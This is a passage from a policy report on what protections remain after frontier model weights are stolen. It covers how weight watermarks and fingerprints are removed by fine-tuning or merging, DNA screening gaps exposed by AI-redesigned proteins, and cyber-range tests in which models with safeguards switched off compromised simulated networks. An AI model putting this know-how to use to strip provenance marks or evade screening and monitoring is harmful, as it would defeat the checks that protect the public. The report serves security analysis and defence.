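The student learned a strong, simple mark well. When the green lists depended on one previous token, the median text from the first version had a p-value of about 7 in a billion. The p-value is the probability that an unmarked text would look at least as strongly marked. When the lists depended on two previous tokens, the student's median p-value was 0.1, which made the mark too weak to be useful, although longer training strengthened it. The marks worked with various sampling settings, so a thief couldn't remove them by changing those settings. But Gu and colleagues found that further training on ordinary text did remove them.

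Gloaguen and colleagues measured this loss more systematically. They made common changes to marked versions of Llama 2 7B and generated 100 texts after each change. The table gives the share of texts the detectors recognised, with thresholds set to flag 5% of unmarked texts. GaussMark works differently from the other marks, by adding a secret pattern of random noise to some of the weights.

| Change to the model | Mark learned by distillation | GaussMark |
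|---|---|---|
| None | 99% | 99% |
| Storing each weight in 4 bits | 98–99% | 95–97% |
| Removing half the weights | 98–100% | 91–97% |
| Merging equally with the unmarked model | 50% | 68% |
| 500 steps of full fine-tuning on web text | 35% | 48% |
| 2,500 steps of full fine-tuning on web text | 22% | 29% |
| 2,500 steps of full fine-tuning on mathematics | 55% | 66% |

The mark therefore survives changes made to run a model on cheaper hardware, but not a modest amount of fine-tuning, so a thief could remove it by accident. Scharff, Gloaguen and colleagues (2026) found in *Making Open-Source Text LLM Watermarks Durable Against Merging* that fine-tuning a model on one subject reduced detection from about 98% to between 15% and 25% on that subject, and to between 28% and 40% on others. Fine-tuning a stolen model to answer harmful requests might therefore weaken the mark most in the answers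 an investigator would want to trace.

More training on marked text makes a watermark somewhat more likely to survive fine-tuning. Gloaguen and colleagues taught the mark to GPT-2, an older and much smaller model, using about nine billion tokens instead of the usual 40 million. After 2,500 steps of fine-tuning on web text, their detector still recognised 84% of the texts, compared with 73% for the standard version. A developer would need over 200 times as much training to get this improvement, and results from such a small model may not apply to a frontier one.

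Scharff and colleagues prepared a model for merging by simulating it during training. At each step they blended the model being trained with the unmarked original,

θ_M = αθ + (1 − α)θ₀,

where θ is the weights being trained, θ₀ is the original weights and α is chosen at random. They then adjusted θ so that the blend would produce marked text. With one common merging method, this raised detection by 25 percentage points on average. It doesn't protect against a thief who fine-tunes the model and never merges it.

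Other recent designs show similar limits. *OpenMarkX* (2025) reports a mark that did better than earlier ones after fine-tuning on mathematics, but detection fell to 37% after 1,500 steps, at a 5% false-alarm rate. In *MarkTune* (2025), detection fell from 96.4% to 58.4% after merging, at a 1% false-alarm rate. *MarkTune* did not test full fine-tuning.

The strongest recent results come from Bakshi, Rastogi and Pruthi (2026), in *OpenStamp*. They change only the model's last layer, a table of weights U that converts the model's internal state h into token scores, Uh. Their version uses

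(U + ΔW)h.

The added part, ΔW, favours a green list selected according to the meaning of the preceding text. Passages with similar meanings get similar lists, which helps the mark survive rewording. The detector compares how likely the text is under the marked model and under the unmarked one:

LLR = (1/T) · Σₜ log(p_marked / p_original).

The OpenStamp watermark was detectable in nearly every text. After a separate model paraphrased the texts, the detector still caught 91% of those from one watermarked model and 79% of those from a second, at a 1% false-alarm rate. The watermark also lasted better than its rivals when Bakshi and colleagues fine-tuned the model on about 60 million tokens of web text. That is a fifth as much text as O'Brien and colleagues used in their attack on filtered models. After ordinary instruction training, however, the detector caught 100% of news texts but only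 70% of answers to instructions.

Bakshi and colleagues also tried discarding the marked layer and training a new one. After 800 million tokens, the model's perplexity, a measure of how unnatural its text is, was still 352, compared with 15 before. Removing the mark this way would be expensive. But the developer has to keep the original layer, because the detector needs both versions, and has to keep it private, because anyone with both can subtract one from the other to find ΔW. A thief who broke in and copied the original model would have a version without the mark.

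A developer of a closed model has little reason to train a mark into its weights. Marking text during sampling usually gives a better combination of writing quality and detectability, and the developer can change the key without retraining the model. A mark in the weights would mainly help if they were stolen or leaked, and it would work best against someone who runs the copy unaltered.

### Fingerprints that show whose model it is

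A text watermark is meant to show that a machine wrote a passage, while an ownership fingerprint is meant to identify a suspicious model as a copy of a particular developer's. *Implicit Identity Technologies for LLMs* (2026), a survey, describes a common fingerprint design in which the developer fine-tunes the model on secret question-and-answer pairs. To test a suspected copy, the developer needs only to prompt it with one of the secret questions and check for the paired answer, which an unrelated model is very unlikely to give.

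This behaviour is in the weights, so it survives copying. The survey lists fine-tuning, merging, distillation and filtering of the answers among the things that can weaken it. *EditMark* (2025) encodes its fingerprint in the order of the model's answers to questions that have several correct answers. According to the paper, strong attacks tailored to the method can remove the fingerprint. Another kind of fingerprint is a pattern in the values of the weights, which the owner can check only by examining the suspected file. *Invariant-based Robust Weights Watermark for Large Language Models* (2025) describes earlier schemes of this kind as not robust enough against fine-tuning and other changes, and proposes a new one.

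A fingerprint could help a developer prove in court that a rival's product uses stolen weights, or help investigators establish that a model circulating online came from a particular theft. Casper and colleagues recommend provenance tools for the related purpose of tracking how open-weight models spread. To check for a fingerprint, however, someone has to find the copy and ask it the secret question, which outsiders can't do if the thief runs it only on a disconnected machine.

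A text watermark can provide evidence of distillation, because a student model trained on marked answers picks up some of the mark. *TextSeal* (2026) tested this by training a three-billion-weight model on a larger model's solutions to 5,000 mathematics problems. All three watermarks tested were clearly detectable in the student. A developer could use such a watermark to support an accusation like Anthropic's against Alibaba, if the answers carried a mark at the time. A watermark wouldn't identify stolen weights this way, because a direct copy hasn't been trained on the marked answers.

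### What a mark can do against misuse

Watermarks are most relevant to misuse that depends on many people believing a human wrote the text. Gu and colleagues give the example of a social media platform that removes machine-written disinformation.

Watermarks are easier to detect in longer text. Suppose 80% of the tokens in a marked message are green, roughly the average in the tests by Kirchenbauer and colleagues. A 20-token post would have a z-score of about 2.7, below the usual threshold. Fifty such posts from one account, checked together, would have a z-score of about 19. A platform could therefore identify an account that posts marked text in bulk even if it couldn't classify any single post. This would have helped less with the dating apps described earlier, because the company running the fraud also ran the platform, so users would have needed their own access to a detector.

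Even a perfect mark would not stop a cyberattack, because the target computer runs a malicious program whether or not its text contains a pattern. Code is also hard to mark. Someone who follows a model's laboratory instructions has no need to publish them, so nobody runs a detector on the text until an investigation begins. A mark might then show that AI was involved, which helps explain how the attack happened but comes too late to prevent it.

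A mark is also unreliable evidence that a particular company's model produced a harmful text. Gu and colleagues trained a less protected model on marked answers from a version of Llama 2 that refused every harmful question in the test. The imitation gave harmful answers to 71% of the questions, and the median p-value for the Llama 2 model's mark in those answers was 0.002. A detector using the strict threshold of three in 100,000 would have left at least half of them unattributed, but a more lenient detector would have attributed many of them to the Llama 2 model. Gu and colleagues conclude that watermarks should not be used to blame a specific model.

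Watermarks lose little protective value when weights are stolen, because people who want unmarked text can already get it from open-weight models. Gloaguen and colleagues made this point when those models were approaching the quality of closed ones. A stolen frontier model could still write more convincing text than open models, and the watermark detector would not help identify it.

### Marking duties and why they don't reach thieves

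Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 of the EU AI Act has required providers of systems that generate text, images, audio or video to mark the output in a machine-readable form. Providers whose systems were already on the market had until 2 December to comply, according to Loyens & Loeff's *AI Act Transparency Obligations* (2026). Following the voluntary code is a recognised way to show compliance, and companies that choose another method must demonstrate that it meets the same requirements.

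The law does not require a particular technique. According to Mondaq's *The EU AI Act’s Transparency Rules Are Now Live*, solutions must be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable "where technically feasible". Companies that use AI professionally must separately disclose deepfakes and some texts on matters of public interest, though texts that have had substantive human review are exempt. Hamit reports that fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover. The rules also apply to companies outside the EU if people use their systems' output inside it.

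California's AI Transparency Act, passed in 2024, is narrower. It applies to providers whose systems have more than a million monthly users, and requires them to mark images, video and audio but not text. Lawmakers later moved its start to August 2026. China, South Korea, India and other US states are also developing or enforcing rules on AI-generated material, according to The Nation's *EU to enforce AI content labelling rules from August 2*.

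The European rules could, in principle, apply to a thief. Mondaq's *EU AI Act Article 50* defines a provider as someone who develops an AI system, or has one developed, and places it on the market or puts it into service under their own name. A criminal who built a chatbot on stolen weights and sold access to Europeans would probably meet this definition. The rules would not cover someone who kept the copy for private, non-professional use, and a small private operation would also fall well below California's threshold of a million users.

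The European rules are hard to enforce against thieves in practice, because national authorities supervise them by examining products and fining identifiable companies. Someone who has already broken into a data centre has little reason to add a watermark to avoid a smaller penalty, and a fine based on turnover would do little to deter a foreign intelligence service. The original developer must keep marking the output of its own service after the theft, but it cannot mark the stolen copy's output.

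## Laboratory skill, materials and DNA screening

Someone who wants to use a stolen model to make a biological or chemical weapon still has to obtain materials and equipment, do the laboratory work and avoid attracting attention. These obstacles come from suppliers, governments and the difficulty of the work, so they remain after a theft, but a capable model may make some of them easier to overcome.

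### Advice is one input among several

An attack succeeds only if every stage of it does. Let p₁ be the chance of a workable plan, p₂ the chance of obtaining what it requires, p₃ the chance of doing the work correctly and p₄ the chance that nobody intervenes. If each is the chance given that the earlier stages succeeded, the overall chance is

P = p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄.

Suppose, for illustration, that the four values are 0.2, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.5, so that P is 0.001. Better advice that raised p₁ to 0.8 would quadruple P, but only to 0.004. If suppliers' checks then cut p₂ to 0.01, P would fall to 0.0004, which is below its original value. However, good advice can also raise p₂, p₃ and p₄, and a widely circulated stolen copy may increase the number of people who try.

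The stages are also easier for some actors than for others. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5’s biology safeguards* cites a 2026 assessment by US intelligence agencies that several states probably have active biological and chemical weapons programmes. Such a state already has laboratories, trained staff and its own sources of materials, so checks on commercial orders would hardly slow it down.

States are also the most likely thieves. In the system card for Mythos 5, Anthropic acknowledges that a sophisticated state that made a determined attempt could have a significant chance of gaining access to the model's biological abilities without safeguards, for instance by stealing the weights. Anthropic does not currently believe that states are prioritizing such attempts. Checks outside the model, such as DNA screening, matter more if the stolen copy spreads from the thief to individuals and small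 groups.

### A laboratory trial with novices

Laboratory work relies partly on tacit knowledge, skill that people learn through practice and find hard to put into words, such as judging by eye whether cells are healthy. Written tests don't measure it. OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, according to *Five lessons from AI biology RCT* (2026), a post on the website of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. That result didn't show whether such a model could help a beginner do the laboratory work.

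*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial of 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. All of them had internet access, and 77 could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The other 76 had no AI tools. Participants worked alone in an equipped laboratory for 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. They received safety training but no instruction in the tasks.

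Three of the five tasks made up the core sequence: growing cells, assembling pieces of DNA, and producing a modified virus of a kind used in gene therapy. Together they resemble the process of making a virus from its known genetic sequence. Four people with models completed the core sequence (5.2%), compared with five without (6.6%). A difference of one person in groups of this size is not evidence that the models hindered participants. Active Site, which ran the trial, points out in *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* that one or two lucky participants could have changed the result.

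The models did seem to help with parts of the work. In the AI group, 68.8% succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3% in the other group, and they did so about six days sooner on average. The AI group was also ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked. After seeing the results, Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks in a statistical model to get a more sensitive estimate. They estimated that success on a typical task was about 1.4 times as likely with AI as without it.

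The table compares this with *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), in which novices spent up to 13 hours on biology problems at a computer and did no laboratory work. A ratio of 1 means the models made no difference.

| What the researchers measured | Ratio, with models to internet only | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on biology problems at a computer | 4.16 | 2.63–6.87 |
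| Core laboratory sequence, as observed | 0.79 | 0.24–2.62 |
| Core laboratory sequence, pooled estimate | 1.32 | 0.69–2.35 |
| Typical laboratory task, pooled estimate | 1.42 | 0.74–2.62 |

The large gain on computer tasks did not appear in the laboratory, but the trial is weak evidence that the models made no difference there. All three laboratory intervals include both a drop in success and more than a doubling. The researchers had planned for 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group to finish the core sequence. At the much lower rates observed, the trial had about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

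Some things were easier in the trial than they would be for a real attacker. Hong and colleagues provided the laboratory and a stock of materials, and participants did not have to combine the separate tasks into one project. But participants weren't allowed to study between sessions, and many made limited use of the models. 40% of participants with access to models never uploaded an image for analysis, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model.

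The models in the trial ran without safety classifiers, as a stolen copy would. But they dated from mid-2025, and GPT-5 was added only towards the end. No randomised laboratory trial with 2026 models appears to have been published.

A November 2026 reanalysis by researchers at RAND, a policy institute, and SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, suggested that newer models might help more. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues, 2026) re-examined the AI group's conversations and laboratory notebooks for the DNA-assembly task. In the original analysis, 56 people requested the correct materials but only 12 finished the task, which implied that poor technique was the main obstacle. The notebooks showed that many had requested several candidate materials and then used the wrong ones. Only 29 made a last attempt that could have worked, so up to 41% of them succeeded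 at the practical work.

The models had often given wrong advice on a step that required no manual skill. Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes, and that the older ones did much worse on the poorly worded questions beginners tend to ask. The 41% may overstate the participants' ability, since those who chose correctly may also have been more careful workers. Still, that figure is a good reason not to apply the estimate of 1.4 to a model stolen in late 2026.

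### Specialist help with planning

Anthropic's tests of Mythos 5 measured planning and design more than laboratory skill. Most of the tests in which people worked with the model used an early helpful-only version, so their results are a reasonable guide to a stolen copy with its refusals removed.

Experts who tested the model on chemical weapons rated its help at or near specialist level in a few areas, including planning how to acquire materials. In a separate exercise, people with doctorates but without the relevant expertise mostly got moderate help. The resulting plans were plausible on paper but depended on untested physics and on scaling up production, neither of which the model could solve. Its instructions for scaling up were so general that only trained chemists could have followed them.

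The model's errors would also hinder a beginner more than an expert. Anthropic found that Mythos 5 made arithmetic mistakes and presented invented quantities as confidently as sourced ones. The only way to tell them apart was to work them out again. The model was more useful to testers with more expertise.

The results in biology were stronger. The most striking came from a harmless exercise in which Anthropic paired six biologists with people skilled at using language models and gave each pair 16 hours to plan the defence of a crop against an imaginary engineered disease. Outside experts estimated that comparable plans would have taken 40 to 95 working days without AI. The average estimate was 72.5 days, or 580 hours at eight hours a day, which is about 36 times as long as each pair was given.

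Two of the three teams without a plant-disease specialist did better than all three teams that had one. The model apparently made up for the missing knowledge, although six teams are too few to show how reliably. The time saved is also uncertain, because no team worked without AI and the graders only estimated how long that would have taken. Nobody carried out the plans, so the 16 hours include none of the laboratory work that most of the novices in the trial failed at.

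Anthropic treats Mythos 5 as able to give significant help to people with basic technical training who want to make known weapons. It concluded that the model can't yet replace the scarce experts a team would need to develop new weapons, but said this was much less clear than for earlier models. It also thinks the model could speed up well-resourced expert teams. A state that stole the weights would probably benefit more than a novice would.

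These judgements come from the company that sells the model. *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside assessment of the next version, recommends that Anthropic run more tests with human participants and let independent organisations assess the risk. Both would help, because the risk depends heavily on what people manage to do with the model's answers.

### Controlled materials and equipment

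Governments restrict some of the materials and equipment needed to make a weapon. The Chemical Weapons Convention bans the use of any toxic chemical as a weapon, but its routine declarations and inspections concentrate on listed chemicals. Countries also license some exports and decide which laboratories may keep certain pathogens.

List-based controls are weaker against unlisted materials. Some of the plans in Anthropic's chemical tests relied on unregulated materials, so a model may help an attacker avoid part of this protection. The plans would not necessarily have worked, because they still faced the scale-up problems. A larger operation also buys more materials and equipment, which gives suppliers more to notice.

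Regulating all useful chemicals would burden the many businesses that need them for ordinary purposes. RAND's researchers don't expect any single safeguard to be enough, so they recommend combining several instead. According to Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA*, these are restricted access to AI, checks on precursors (the ingredients of a dangerous substance), detection of misuse, and plans for deterring and responding to attacks. Only the restrictions on AI access would stop working against someone who has the weights.

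### How DNA screening works

Many biologists order synthetic DNA online by sending a company the sequence they want, which the company then makes and delivers. *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) traces the concern about misuse to 2002, when scientists showed they could make a virus by chemical synthesis. By the mid-2000s, private groups had written software that DNA companies could use to check their orders.

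Screening a DNA order has two stages. Software first compares the order with a database of sequences of concern, usually linked to pathogens or toxins. If it finds a match, staff look into the customer, the institution and the intended use before deciding whether to fill the order. The second stage is necessary because researchers who develop vaccines and treatments have good reasons to order some of the same sequences.

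How well the software works depends on its database. Microsoft's *The Paraphrase Project* explains that governments do not organise their lists of dangerous agents by sequence, so someone has to work out which stretches of DNA the software should look for. The International Gene Synthesis Consortium, an association of DNA companies, maintains a shared database for this purpose. In 2025 it set up a separate body that is working with outside experts on an agreed list.

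Members of the consortium also voluntarily follow a common screening procedure. Jason Gammack, whose company makes synthetic DNA, calls the system "largely an honor system" in *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System*. Screening costs money, delays some orders and sometimes requires turning a customer away, so a company that skips it may win customers from those that screen.

The public record does not show how well suppliers screen. In *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, two biosecurity specialists at the Nuclear Threat Initiative describe the existing arrangement as a patchwork in which companies vouch for themselves. Monrad and colleagues (2026), in *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, propose that by 2030 more than 80% of suppliers should screen both orders and customers, and 90% should identify sequences of concern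 when testers pose as real buyers. Their organisation, Sentinel Bio, funds work on DNA security and helped pay for the laboratory trial.

Monrad and colleagues also want companies and governments to leave some uncertainty about which suppliers might let an order through. This is sensible, because an attacker could use a public ranking to choose a supplier. It also means outsiders will probably never see detailed results for individual companies.

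### AI-redesigned proteins

Screening DNA against a database of known sequences works best for threats that resemble something in the database. Much DNA carries instructions for making proteins, and two proteins with different sequences can sometimes do the same job. AI design tools can suggest alternative versions of a protein, which is useful for developing medicines but could also disguise a toxin.

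In October 2025 *Science* published a Microsoft-led study, *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools*. The researchers used openly available software to design variants of proteins of concern, producing more than 75,000 according to WBHM's *AI designs for dangerous DNA can slip past biosecurity measures, study shows*. The screening tools that DNA companies use could not reliably detect the redesigned sequences.

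The researchers worked on the problem for ten months before publishing it. In that time, according to Microsoft's *Researchers find and help fix a hidden biosecurity threat*, they developed a software update that went to DNA companies around the world. The updated tools caught far more of the variants that seemed most likely to keep their original function, but still missed a small fraction.

A missed variant may not be a working toxin, since redesigning a protein can stop it from functioning. The study also tested only the matching software, not the customer checks. But it does show that an unchanged screening tool can become less effective when attackers gain new design software.

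The researchers found the weakness using design tools that were free to download, so they didn't need a stolen model. A stolen general-purpose model might help a less skilled person use such tools, and Anthropic tests its own models for a related ability, designing DNA that gets past screening. But weight theft didn't create the weakness, which anyone with the right training could already have exploited.

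### The rules in late 2026

On 5 November 2026 the White House issued a national policy that replaced its 2024 framework for DNA screening. People and organisations that receive federal money for life-science research will have to buy synthetic DNA and RNA, and the machines that make them, only from certified suppliers. The policy takes effect in stages and will be in full force in October 2027, so most of its protection is not yet in place at the end of 2026.

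A certified supplier must verify its customers, report suspicious orders, and keep records for at least eight years. It must also screen every order above a minimum length with software that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US government agency, has verified. NIST will test the software and the suppliers and maintain the list of sequences of concern. NTI reports that an institution that commits a violation can lose its funding immediately and be barred from federal money for up to five years, and that one researcher's violation can count against the whole institution.

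The policy also covers benchtop synthesisers, machines that make DNA in the customer's own laboratory. A laboratory with one can avoid ordering from a DNA company, so checks on those companies don't apply. Under the new rules, the machine may run only jobs that verified screening software has authorised, with limited exceptions for offline use. But the rules apply only to new machines, as 王 (2026) reports in *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*, a Chinese account of a news story in *Science*. The policy encourages but does not require manufacturers to buy back or exchange the many older machines already in use.

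The policy does not cover private laboratories, companies or individuals who take no federal research money. A supplier that also serves federally funded customers may screen everyone, but one that sells only to customers without that funding has little reason to pay for screening. NIST's part of the work also depends on funding that 王 describes as uncertain, and a later administration could revise the policy.

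Congress could close the gap in coverage. A Senate bill introduced in January 2026 would direct the Secretary of Commerce to make gene synthesis providers screen their orders and customers, according to National Law Review's *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework* (2026). In June, leaders of American DNA manufacturers and the chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI signed an open letter in favour of mandatory screening, according to FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026). FAI helped to organise the letter. By mid-November both houses had bills before them, but neither had become law.

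The UK government published screening guidance in October 2024, which suppliers follow voluntarily. In December 2025 the European Commission proposed a Biotech Act that would require suppliers to screen, but it is not binding until the European Parliament and the member states adopt it. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, suggests that American rules may influence suppliers elsewhere in the meantime, because foreign companies that want American customers have a commercial reason to comply.

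### Detection by suppliers and police

Someone preparing an attack may also be detected while buying equipment or shipping materials. The new US policy makes detection more likely when they order DNA, because screening companies will report flagged orders directly to federal authorities such as the FBI, and suppliers will report concerns they can't resolve. The records may also help investigators look for earlier orders by the same customer.

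Authorities are less prepared to recognise dangerous material once somebody has it. Homeland Security Newswire's *Enhancing Border Biosecurity in the Age of AI-Enabled Biology* reports that American border agents can seize suspicious biological samples but have no standard procedure for identifying them. An unlabelled tube of engineered material can look like any other laboratory sample. The article also mentions unlicensed laboratories in the United States that authorities discovered only by accident.

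These failures predate any theft of a frontier model, but a model could make detection even harder. The chemical experts who tested Mythos 5 found it useful for keeping an operation secret, including on points a scientist would overlook. The developer would not see such questions put to a stolen copy, so suppliers and police would be the main remaining sources of warning.

### Whether the checks survive theft unchanged

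Checks outside the model, such as DNA screening, remain in place after its weights are stolen, but how much misuse they prevent may change because it depends on what the person trying to get past them knows.

Hands-on skill is probably the check that better models weaken most directly. Bad advice was part of what held the novices back in 2025, and newer models give better advice. Beginners still have to learn physical techniques, though a model that can examine photographs of their work may help them learn faster. Nobody has measured how much faster, so neither the trial's low completion rates nor the impressive plans from the Mythos 5 tests are enough to establish what a novice could do with a copy stolen today.

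Controls on materials and DNA can stop even someone who knows exactly what to do, because a supplier can refuse the order. A model might help that person write a more convincing explanation or find an unregulated alternative, but a careful supplier can still independently confirm the buyer's identity and institution.

Much of this weakening would happen even without a theft. Almost 90% of the participants in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* said they had little difficulty getting sensitive biological information from models despite the safeguards. A stolen copy adds most where the developer's classifiers had blocked information that other models could not supply. It adds less if the developer had filtered the relevant knowledge out of the training data.

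Screening companies can also respond after a theft. The Microsoft-led team improved detection with a software update, without needing cooperation from anyone who had the design tools. Governments can also add materials to their lists, though usually more slowly. Britain is now funding research on such defences. Its new AI Biosecurity Lab will have £100 million of government money and up to £200 million in commitments from OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Hindustan Times. But a screening update protects only the suppliers that install it, and in late 2026 many suppliers are still not required to screen at all.

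## Network defences, fraud checks and computing hardware

Someone who uses a stolen model for hacking or fraud still needs enough chips to run it, and has to get past the defences of the networks they attack or the checks of the banks and platforms their victims use. These obstacles remain after a theft, as DNA screening does, but hacking and fraud don't require a laboratory or a DNA supplier.

### What protects a network

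Patching a program means installing its maker's fix for a flaw, after which exploits for that flaw no longer work. Segmentation divides a network into parts, so that breaking into one computer doesn't open all the others. Monitoring means watching for unusual activity, and larger organisations employ a security team that can disconnect a machine during an attack. Multi-factor login requires a second proof of identity, so a stolen password isn't enough. A passkey replaces the password with a cryptographic key on the user's device that works only with the genuine site, so a fake login page can't collect it.

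These measures address the ways most attackers get in. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre found that 88% of incidents at large organisations began in one of four ways, according to ITPro's *‘AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had’*. Attackers exploited public-facing applications, exploited remote-access services, sent phishing messages or misused valid accounts. Patching mainly helps against the first two, and passkeys and multi-factor login against the others.

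Network defences are nonetheless a thinner protection than the obstacles to making a weapon. A model can only advise on laboratory work, whereas an AI agent can carry out much of a cyberattack itself. Failure is also cheap. A novice in the laboratory trial could spend eight weeks without finishing, but an attacker whose attempt on one network fails can try another the same day. If each of n networks independently has a chance p of falling, the chance that at least one falls is

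1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

With p = 2% and 100 networks, the chance of at least one break-in is about 87%. Real networks share software and weaknesses, so the chances aren't independent, but the formula shows why a defence that usually works can still let an attacker in somewhere. This matters less to an attacker who wants one particular target.

Network defence also has no equivalent of the DNA company that can refuse an order on everyone's behalf. Each organisation has to protect its own network, and many do it badly. UK ministers wrote to businesses in April 2026 that most successful attacks still exploit simple weaknesses such as outdated software and weak passwords, according to Eastern Eye's *3 steps businesses must take to avoid AI cyberattacks*. The Straits Times' *Britain must expect AI-powered attack on critical infrastructure within two years* reports that Richard Horne, the NCSC's chief executive,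 expects incidents to rise because attackers can now find long-tolerated vulnerabilities at scale, not because of new kinds of attack.

### Tests on simulated networks

AISI measures how far models get against such defences on cyber ranges, simulated networks where the attacker has a defined goal. Its range "The Last Ones" imitates a corporate network and takes 32 steps to complete. AISI estimates that human experts would need about 20 hours to do so, according to The Decoder's *Claude Mythos can autonomously compromise weakly defended enterprise networks end-to-end*. In April 2026, Mythos Preview became the first model to complete the range.

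AISI built the range with weaknesses common in real networks, including outdated software, configuration errors and reused passwords. A second range, "Doing Life", is similar but has some basic defences. Every machine runs anti-virus software, older, less secure protocols are switched off, and computers must sign their traffic so that an attacker can't alter it on the way. A third, "Cooling Tower", simulates an industrial control system.

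| Range | Solved by | Not solved by |
|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Mythos 5 (6 of 10 attempts), Mythos Preview (6 of 10), GPT-5.5 (3 of 10) | |
| Cooling Tower | Mythos Preview (3 of 10) | Mythos 5 |
| Doing Life | No model tested by June 2026 | Mythos 5, Mythos Preview |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra (12 of 12), GPT-6 Astra (11 of 11 completed runs) | GPT-5.6 Sol |

The results for Mythos 5 come from AISI's findings in Anthropic's system card, and those for GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview on the first two ranges from tests that the UK AI Security Institute reported in May. An open-weight model can already do some of this. Kimi K3 finished The Last Ones once in ten attempts, according to Callahan (2026), in *Kimi K3 Assisted Offensive Cyber Ops ‘Without Pushback.’*

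In June, basic defences seemed to make a large difference. Mythos 5 completed the weakly defended network in more than half of its attempts, but no model got beyond step 21 of 23 on Doing Life, which had basic defences. AISI still counted this near miss as further evidence that models can move through a small network with baseline security when nobody responds to the attack.

The last row of the table, which AISI published on 1 December, comes from a different kind of test network, called Zero Energy. AISI spent five months building it, and the NCSC helped review the design. The network has three separately managed parts, a dedicated workstation for administrators, signed or encrypted internal traffic and automated protection on its machines. The earlier ranges had a weak path for the models to find, but AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes Zero Energy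 as having no intentionally planted route in. The models started without login credentials and had to take control of the research department's Windows systems.

After 12 successes in 12 runs, the true success rate under the same conditions could still be as low as about 78%, at 95% confidence. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50 (Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*). AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so the results are a reasonable guide to what a stolen copy could do once it no longer refused.

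The test was easier than a real attack. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* (2026) lists AISI's caveats, including a router error that let the models reach protected internal services without first breaking into the outer machines. GPT-5.6 Sol failed on the same range, so the error alone doesn't explain the success, but the test gives little evidence about whether models can break in from outside. Some of Windows' built-in protections were off for technical reasons, and the systems lacked the latest patches. The network was also small and had no cloud identity service, which most organisations now use.

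AISI still calls its findings a lower bound. A larger budget, better software around the model or human guidance could improve the results, and a competent thief might supply any of these.

No security team or automated system acted on alarms in any of AISI's four ranges, and this was the most important defence left out. The median run took 15.4 hours, which would give an attentive team time to notice the attack and disconnect machines, though a team that works only office hours might miss a whole attack overnight. The models might also set off fewer alarms if they were penalised for being noticed, which they were not in these tests.

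Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, warned against reading the result as proof that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation or evade a capable security team. But he thought it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could compromise some British company networks on their own. Defenders can no longer assume that hardening alone will stop the best models, but it still stopped GPT-5.6 Sol, so the protection it gives depends on which model the thief took.

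No later result for Doing Life appears to have been published, so it isn't known whether the Astra models could finish it. There is also no result for Anthropic's newest Mythos model. eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* reports that Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1 from AISI before release.

### Fixing flaws before attackers find them

A model good at finding flaws can also help defenders fix them. In April 2026, Anthropic began Project Glasswing by giving Mythos Preview to a limited group of cyber defenders and providers of critical software infrastructure, so they could repair their products before attackers had a similar model. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) puts the initiative at more than $100 million.

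Unlike a classifier, this protection works through the repaired software. If a company has fixed a flaw and its customers have installed the fix, stealing the model doesn't bring the flaw back. The stolen model may be excellent at finding weaknesses, but defenders who used it first will have fixed some of them.

Mozilla found 271 vulnerabilities in version 150 of its Firefox browser with Mythos's help. TechRadar's *Mythos and friends could be a 'net positive' for UK cyber security* compares this with the 22 that Mozilla found in Firefox 148 using the older Claude Opus 4.6. The two counts come from different versions of the browser, and neither measures how many of the flaws an attacker could have used. But they suggest that software checked with one model may still contain many flaws that a better one can find. Defenders therefore gain least from a new model if a thief takes it before they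 have had time to use it.

Britain has found and repaired over 1,000 flaws in government systems through two pilot schemes that used frontier models, according to ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*. The UK AI Security Institute spent two weeks using several models to look for configuration errors in a test version of its own cloud platform, and found and fixed several real problems. Such errors are specific to each organisation, so a software maker's patch can't correct them.

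In August, OpenAI gave vetted members of Daybreak, its programme for defenders, a version of GPT-5.6 Sol with fewer restrictions on cyber work, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026).

Defenders' head start can be short. Within about a month of Mythos Preview's announcement, AISI found OpenAI's GPT-5.5 nearly as good at hacking, and Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) concluded that the defenders' advantage was disappearing faster than expected. Haigh cites AISI's estimate that open-weight models lag the frontier by four to six months, and expects open models comparable to Astra in cyber ability during 2027. Stealing the weights would shorten that wait for the thief.

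A patch also protects only the machines that have installed it. Suppose, for illustration, that half of the remaining machines install a fix each week. After t weeks, the share still exposed is

(1/2)ᵗ,

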